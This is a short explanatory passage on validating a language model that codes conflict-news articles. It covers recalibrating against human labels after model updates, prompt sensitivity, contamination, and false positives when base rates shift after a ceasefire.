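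The human labels are still useful after a model update because the right answers stay the same. The group can run the new model on the labeled articles and calculate a new correction the same day. If both corrections work, the old and new models should give similar corrected totals for the same month, even if their raw totals differ. The group should also run the new model twice on the same articles to see how often its answers vary by chance. The new model may have learned about some of these events in training, so the next monthly sample is an important check. Small prompt changes need testing too, since even the order of the codebook's entries can affect the answers.

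After a coup, a ceasefire or the appearance of a new armed group, rerunning the model on old articles won't help, because the new articles are different. A ceasefire could make attacks so rare that most of the model's "attack" records are false, even if it reads articles as well as before. Until the group using the model has labelled enough new articles, it should publish totals from this period as provisional and have a person check every reported breach of the ceasefire.
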